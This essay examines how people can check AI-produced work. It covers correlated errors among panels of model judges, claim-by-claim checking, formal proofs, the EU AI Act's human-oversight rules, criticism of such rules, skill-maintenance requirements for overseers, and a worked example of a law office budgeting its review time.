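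The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If the judges had made errors independently at the same rates, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine agreed on 319 questions and were wrong on about 29 of them. Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer, and people often disagree on such questions, so some of the errors may be defensible readings. But on three other sets of questions, the panel's nine votes also gave about as much information as two independent votes.

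If two checkers each missed 10% of errors and their misses had a correlation of 0.39, about 4.5% of errors would get past both (0.01 + 0.39 × 0.09). That is close to the 5% in the simple example and more than four times the 1% expected if the misses were independent.

A different kind of evidence should help more than another model's opinion. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) took panels of models that judge code and replaced one model's vote with the result of running a set of tests. In the three main configurations, this raised accuracy by 10 to 23 percentage points on cases that the panel had decided by a single vote. It made no difference in other cases, because one vote can't overturn a larger majority. A unanimously wrong panel therefore stays wrong unless the test result can overrule it. For factual claims, *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes checking a panel's riskier approvals against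 sources.

### Splitting an answer into claims

A long report is hard to judge as a whole, so a checker can assess its claims one at a time. One model lists the factual claims, a search finds a source for each, and a model checks whether the source supports the claim. The user then gets a list of doubtful claims instead of a single verdict. Onweller and colleagues used much the same procedure to test citations.

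An AI checker might roughly halve the assistant's work on the briefing from the first section and leave slightly fewer errors. Six of the briefing's thirty claims are wrong. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, models that checked their own claims rejected 21 of 26 wrong claims and 3 of 12 correct ones. A checker that performed as well would flag about five of the briefing's wrong claims and six of its correct ones. The assistant would look up these 11 and, at her usual detection rate of 75%, miss one or two of the wrong ones. Including the one the checker missed, about 2.4 errors would remain on average, compared with three after her twenty look-ups.

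Those rates come from only 38 claims of a rather different kind, so the example is not a forecast. But it shows that a mediocre checker can be useful if someone follows up its warnings. If the assistant deleted all the flagged claims without checking them, she would lose six true ones.

Splitting a document into claims also loses information. Checking each claim separately can't reveal an omission, such as a detail missing from a clinical note, or a false conclusion suggested by placing one true sentence after another, so someone still has to read the whole document.

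### Tests and formal proofs

Users don't have to trust the model that wrote a formal proof, because a proof checker such as Lean accepts only complete proofs. The model's failed attempts therefore don't mislead anyone. Better models produce more proofs, but people do almost none of the additional checking.

Catalini and colleagues, who are otherwise pessimistic about checking, call this "easy verification". In their view, people can safely use AI to discover proofs or predict how proteins fold, because they can confirm the result without understanding how the model found it. The advantage also appeared in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, where the program with an answer key was a better source of rewards than the judge with or without a critic.

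Software tests prove less when the same model writes both the program and the tests, because both can rest on the same misreading of the request. Suppose a user asks for all orders "since March", meaning to include March, and the model leaves that month out. If it writes the tests from the same reading, the program will pass them all. Having the user confirm a few examples would help, but writing the tests before the program would not.

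Most office work has no formal statement or complete set of tests, so how much of it a machine can check depends on how much people can put into a checkable form.

### Checklists and false confidence

Cunningham predicts that documents will come with a checklist, filled in by several language models, of whether the factual claims are accurate, the argument is consistent, the central idea is new and the writing is readable. A tax return would come with a check against each tax rule, and an insurance decision with a comparison to close precedents. He thinks readers would rely less on the author's credentials because they could test the work itself.

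This is only a prediction, and a reader could trust some of the boxes much more than others. Tax rules are written down, so a model can go through them one by one. Whether an idea is new depends on everything others have published, and the models in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* did badly on that question. Ticks from three different models would count as only about 1.7 independent votes if their errors were as correlated as those of Kohli's panel.

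Catalini and colleagues warn that such checks create false confidence. As AI checking gets cheaper, more work will be marked as approved, and the share that appears verified will stay high even if shared errors accumulate. They don't estimate the effect of shared errors, but the calculation with Kohli's correlation gives a rough idea. It suggests that two checkers that each miss 10% of errors would together miss four or five times as many as they would if their misses were independent. This multiple grows as the checkers improve. If each missed only 1% and the correlation stayed at 0.39, the pair would miss about 0.4%, roughly 40 times what independence implies.

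Suppose a company publishes 10,000 claims, of which 1,000 are wrong. An AI checker that misses 10% of the errors leaves 100. Adding a second checker that shares half of the first one's misses leaves at least 50. Cunningham is right that the extra check is worthwhile, since it can remove up to half of the remaining errors at very little cost. But a manager who assumes that the two checkers are independent expects only 10 errors to remain. If she therefore dismisses human reviewers who would have caught more errors than the second checker did, the company ends up with more errors than before.

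The outcome thus depends on what a tick stands for. A tick is strong evidence if it records that a program recomputed the totals, or that a model found the figure on a named page of the annual report. It adds much less if it records only that a model read the text and found no problem. Catalini and colleagues also recommend tamper-evident records of which model, tools and data produced a result. A checklist needs such records too, so that readers can be sure the ticks belong to the version they are reading.

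### What people still have to judge

Someone has to decide what the work is for. The assistant's director may want to know about lawsuits against the company he is meeting, but a briefing that omits them can pass every check if nobody put lawsuits on the checklist. Even in mathematics, people still have to confirm that a formal proof addresses the right problem.

People also have to choose the sources. A checker that compares a revenue figure with the company's press release can confirm only that the two agree. The assistant has to decide whether a press release is good enough or she needs audited accounts. A model can suggest better sources, but if it also judges their quality, its mistakes will affect every claim it checks against them.

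Elasky and colleagues suggest auditing a critic before anyone uses it, to find out whether it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and whether the judge really verifies what the critic says. Planted errors, like those in OpenAI's experiment, can provide the data and also reveal blind spots that checkers share. If two checkers each miss 20 of 200 planted errors and their misses are independent, about two errors will get past both. If ten or more do, the second checker is adding much less than it seems to. The planted errors have to resemble the ones models really make, and a company has to repeat the test when it changes the checker or the model whose work is being checked.

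The guarantees in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* depend on two rates that each user has to supply, which are how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If a check done correctly passes 5% of false claims, and the person makes mistakes 10% of the time that always let the claim through, 14.5% of false claims will be missed (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05). A check that passes only 1% would reduce this to 10.9%. To get below 10%, the person would have to make fewer mistakes, which may be difficult for someone who has lost practice because the automatic checker is usually right.

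## Oversight rules and deciding what to check

An organisation that can't check everything has to decide who checks what, and for some AI systems the law limits its choices. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) describes the European Union's AI Act as the first comprehensive law on the risks of AI. The Act's oversight rules cover only "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5 to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. The rules wouldn't cover an assistant's briefing about a company or most programming.

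### What the AI Act requires

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design each system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to reject or reverse an output and stop the system safely.

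The person overseeing a system doesn't have to look at every output. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that someone who monitors a running system and can step in may protect people better than someone who has to take part in every decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities.

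The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a risk. Authority alone doesn't resolve the double bind that Woods described, because an overseer may still be unable to tell when the machine is wrong.

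These duties aren't in force yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* says they take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III of the Act, such as education and asylum, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate (Annex I). artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* lists the same dates for deployers. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, explains that the technical standards companies need to comply were late. It also softened a related duty covering all AI systems. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

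Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't specify how overseers stay competent once AI does the routine work. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), based on interviews with people in industry, adds that the Act leaves open overseers' qualifications and independence. A hospital could train its overseers thoroughly in 2027 and find in 2030 that they can no longer do the job without the AI. Article 26 would still require them to be competent, but it doesn't require the hospital to test them.

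Article 14 mentions only awareness of automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that providers should have to reduce it, because the article demands effective oversight. Proving that an overseer relied too much on a system is difficult, however, because one bad decision rarely proves bias and often nobody can say for certain what the right decision was. In one of Laux and Ruschemeier's examples, a provider promises that its hiring tool will select every group at a rate at least 80% as high as the most successful group's. The tool picks four of ten men and three of ten women, so the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. An overseer who approves the list may have trusted the tool too much, or may have had good reasons to consider the selection fair. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could check the time stamps for approvals that came too quickly.

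A regulator could instead test oversight before anything goes wrong. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare checklists with direct tests of overseers. An auditor with a checklist can confirm with little effort that overseers received training and that a stop button exists. The checklist alone would be a poor safeguard, because someone who approves every output unread could still pass it. To find out whether overseers notice errors, testers would have to watch them work and count the faulty outputs they catch. This takes time and expertise, and the result may not hold after the system is updated or the staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, with a test when the checklist leaves doubts.

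### Green's objection and some replies

Oversight rules that don't work may do more harm than good. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policies and proposals from around the world. Of these, 20 restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and 7 require "meaningful" human involvement. Green finds little evidence that any of these protect people. An official who signs whatever the computer recommends can satisfy a ban on purely automated decisions. Officials who use their discretion often use it badly. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were, and American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants. Automation bias also persists after training and explicit instructions to verify.

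Green also argues that such rules let agencies adopt algorithms they would otherwise have had to reject. An agency that doesn't trust an algorithm to decide alone can add a human reviewer, but if the reviewer can't correct the algorithm's mistakes, the decisions are no safer. Green's main example is a case in which Wisconsin's supreme court let judges use a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is pointless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, the court's worries about errors and bias remain.

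Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and to win public approval before using it. Laux accepts much of the criticism but notes that researchers still dispute the evidence on human bias. He wants institutions to plan for fallible overseers through measures such as collective decisions and limited terms. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* also questions the AI Act's assumptions about human judgment, but holds that oversight is still necessary. These replies don't refute most of Green's evidence. They differ from Green mostly on how to organise oversight, which Green doesn't propose to abandon either.

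Green's evidence mostly concerns predictions that nobody can look up, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, but a lawyer can look up a citation that a language model provides. His pessimism therefore applies more to a model's judgment of a job applicant than to the factual claims in a briefing. His demand for evidence beforehand still makes sense for both, and a company could meet it by measuring how many errors its reviewers catch.

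### Rules that require practice

Nuclear and airline regulators already require operators and pilots to stay in practice. According to Gan and Gan, an American reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role each quarter to keep an active licence. Anyone who falls short has to work 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also take an operating test every year and rehearse specified emergencies, on a simulator if necessary. An airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the preceding 90 days.

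Such minimums are useful only if they count the right activity. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often, because constant use of automation doesn't reinforce manual skills. Three years later, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the agency lacked a good way to determine how often pilots did so. The evidence that practice rules preserve skill is also indirect, since it comes mainly from observational studies of pilots.

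Hours at work would be a particularly bad measure for people who check AI output, because someone who spends 60 hours a quarter approving correct documents gets hardly any practice at finding errors. Gan and Gan suggest adapting the reactor rules to require a minimum amount of checking without AI, a regular test without AI, and supervised work for anyone who falls below the minimum. The minimum would depend on the share of errors people need to catch and how long new training takes to work.

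A test would need documents the checker hasn't seen, some with errors someone else has identified or planted. It would also have to count the correct documents she rejects. Using more correct documents makes the result more precise. In Gan and Gan's illustration, increasing their number from 100 to 400, alongside 100 faulty ones, reduces the uncertainty about a checker's skill by about a third. At ten minutes each, those 500 documents would take 83 hours to check, so an employer would probably have to test a team rather than each person.

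A practice rule could also include a plan for days when the AI checker is unavailable. In the same illustration, when a strong checker first fails, people who have come to depend on it can raise their detection rate from 21.5% to 50.6% by sending more doubtful cases for a second look and accepting false alarms on 20% of correct outputs instead of 5%. This takes no extra skill, but someone has to deal with the additional false alarms.

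### Forty hours in a law office

Suppose a law office has 40 hours a month to check 400 documents that a model drafted. Eighty are court filings, and the other 320 are routine letters that the office can correct later. One document in ten contains a serious error. A full check catches 80% of errors and takes 15 minutes, so the office has time to check 160 documents. A missed error wastes 50 hours of someone's time in a filing and one hour in a letter. The table gives the average results of several policies.

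| Policy | Documents checked | Errors caught | Missed in filings | Missed in letters | Cost of missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 | 0 | 8 | 32 | 432 hours |
| Random sample | 160 | 12.8 | 5.4 | 21.8 | 294 hours |
| All filings, then random letters | 160 | 12.8 | 1.6 | 25.6 | 106 hours |
| The same, with 20 planted errors | 120 | 9.6 | 1.6 | 28.8 | 109 hours |
| Source check of every document | 400 | 24 | 3.2 | 12.8 | 173 hours |
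| Full check of filings, source check of letters | 280 | 18.4 | 1.6 | 20 | 100 hours |
| Model drafts only 160 documents | 160 | 12.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 82 hours |

Checking the filings first catches no more errors than checking a random sample, but it cuts the cost of missed errors by almost two thirds. The office can also use the time better by considering which mistakes it can undo. Laux distinguishes overseers who take part in a decision from those who review it afterwards. The office needs to check filings before they go out, but it can audit letters a week later.

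A 15-minute check of a letter saves less than five minutes on average, so by the earlier rule the letters aren't worth checking. The office should still audit some of them, because it may have misjudged them. A "routine" letter might contain a filing deadline, or the model might be much worse at letters than at briefs. If the office checks 80 letters picked at random and finds no errors, it can be fairly confident that fewer than 4% of the letters contain an error its checkers would recognise.

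At first, planting errors takes more time than it saves. If each takes half an hour to prepare and check, 20 take up ten hours, and the office misses about three more real errors in letters. But the office learns whether its checkers really catch 80% of errors. If they catch only half, the office is missing four errors in filings a month instead of 1.6, and loses another 120 hours as a result. Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate. If the checkers catch 16, their true detection rate could be anywhere from 58% to 92%. After six months at the same rate, the range narrows to between 72% and 86%.

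For a source check, the model must attach the passage that supports each claim. Under the table's assumptions, this reduces a check to six minutes but also lowers the detection rate to 60%, because the checker can't find omissions by reading the attached passages. The checker should open each passage in a court database, because the model may have misquoted it. Myers (2026), in *Cheap AI Output Can Still Be Expensive Work. Here's How to Tell*, recommends more generally that reviewers have a way to check the facts without relying on the AI. Myers, who runs a firm that helps companies adopt AI, offers no data, but the invented citations in court filings support his advice.

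The last policy loses the least time to missed errors, but someone else has to write the other 240 letters. If the model wrote them and nobody checked them, they would contain 24 errors and lose the office 24 hours, or six minutes per letter. The office should let the model write them if that saves more than six minutes per letter. An unchecked filing, however, loses the office an average of five hours. Myers advises against automating any task whose hardest cases take too long to check in a working day, a rule that is sensible for filings but too strict for letters.

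### Should people always verify?

Employers and universities often tell people to check everything an AI produces. Under that rule, the law office would have six minutes per document. If hurried checks without attached sources caught 40% of errors, the office would catch 16, more than with 160 full checks. But it would miss almost five errors in filings and lose 259 hours in total instead of 106.

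Rowe makes a different objection in *"Always verify AI" trains students to trust it more, not less*. Universities hope that students who check AI's answers will discover how often it is wrong. But as models improve, obvious errors disappear and the plausible ones remain, so students check, find nothing, and conclude that the model is reliable. They also lose the habit of checking because it seldom turns up an error.

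For example, suppose a model's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, but the remaining errors are so subtle that students catch only 25% of them, down from 80%. Students then find errors in 0.5% of answers, down from 8%. The error rate has fallen by a factor of five, but to students it seems to have fallen by a factor of sixteen.

Rowe has no data on students, and some of the added trust is justified because the model did improve. With any model, the errors left after a check are the ones the checker missed, so the argument depends on how quickly errors become harder to catch. Research on rare items in visual search makes such an effect plausible, but doesn't show how large it is for written answers.

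Teachers and employers can restore the missing feedback by using answers whose errors they already know. A teacher could hand out 20 answers, four of them wrong, and then show students which errors they missed. This works even if the model is almost never wrong. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, feedback combined with small bonuses helped people reject wrong answers. Rowe wants exercises with "a feedback structure that rewards checking". He also wants students to learn which claims they can check independently and which they have to take on trust.

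Planted errors show students how well they check but not how often the model is wrong. A student who sees four planted errors in 20 answers may conclude that the model is wrong a fifth of the time and start rejecting good answers. The teacher should tell students that the errors were planted and give them a separate estimate of the model's error rate, based on a random sample that an expert has checked without hurrying.

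### Who pays when a check fails

A full check of a filing takes the law office 15 minutes and saves an average of four hours. Part of that saving goes to the client and the court, but the office gains from checking as long as it bears more than about 6% of the cost of a missed error. If a better model lowers the error rate from 10% to 1%, the check saves 24 minutes on average. It is still worth doing overall, but the office gains from it only if it bears more than 63% of the cost, so liability matters more when errors are rare.

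The EU is also changing who pays when a product causes harm. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) describes the revised Product Liability Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive includes duties to disclose evidence. It also has courts presume in some cases, such as when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, that a product was defective or caused the harm unless the defendant proves otherwise. This gives developers a stronger reason to prevent errors, but users still have their own duties. In the invented-citation cases, courts sanctioned the people who filed the documents.

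Laux and Ruschemeier write that a provider could face a substantial fine under the AI Act if it fails to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias. They warn that providers might respond by designing systems that encourage overseers to reject too many decisions. Rejecting good decisions would harm the deployer and the people those decisions concern.

Liability can also fall on the wrong person. Green describes how Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. The chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators could have been more careful, but they hadn't chosen the system. If they alone are held responsible for its mistakes, the people who chose it have little reason to replace it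 or to give investigators more time. In the law office, the partner who decides that 40 hours are enough for 400 documents should be at least partly liable when an error gets through.
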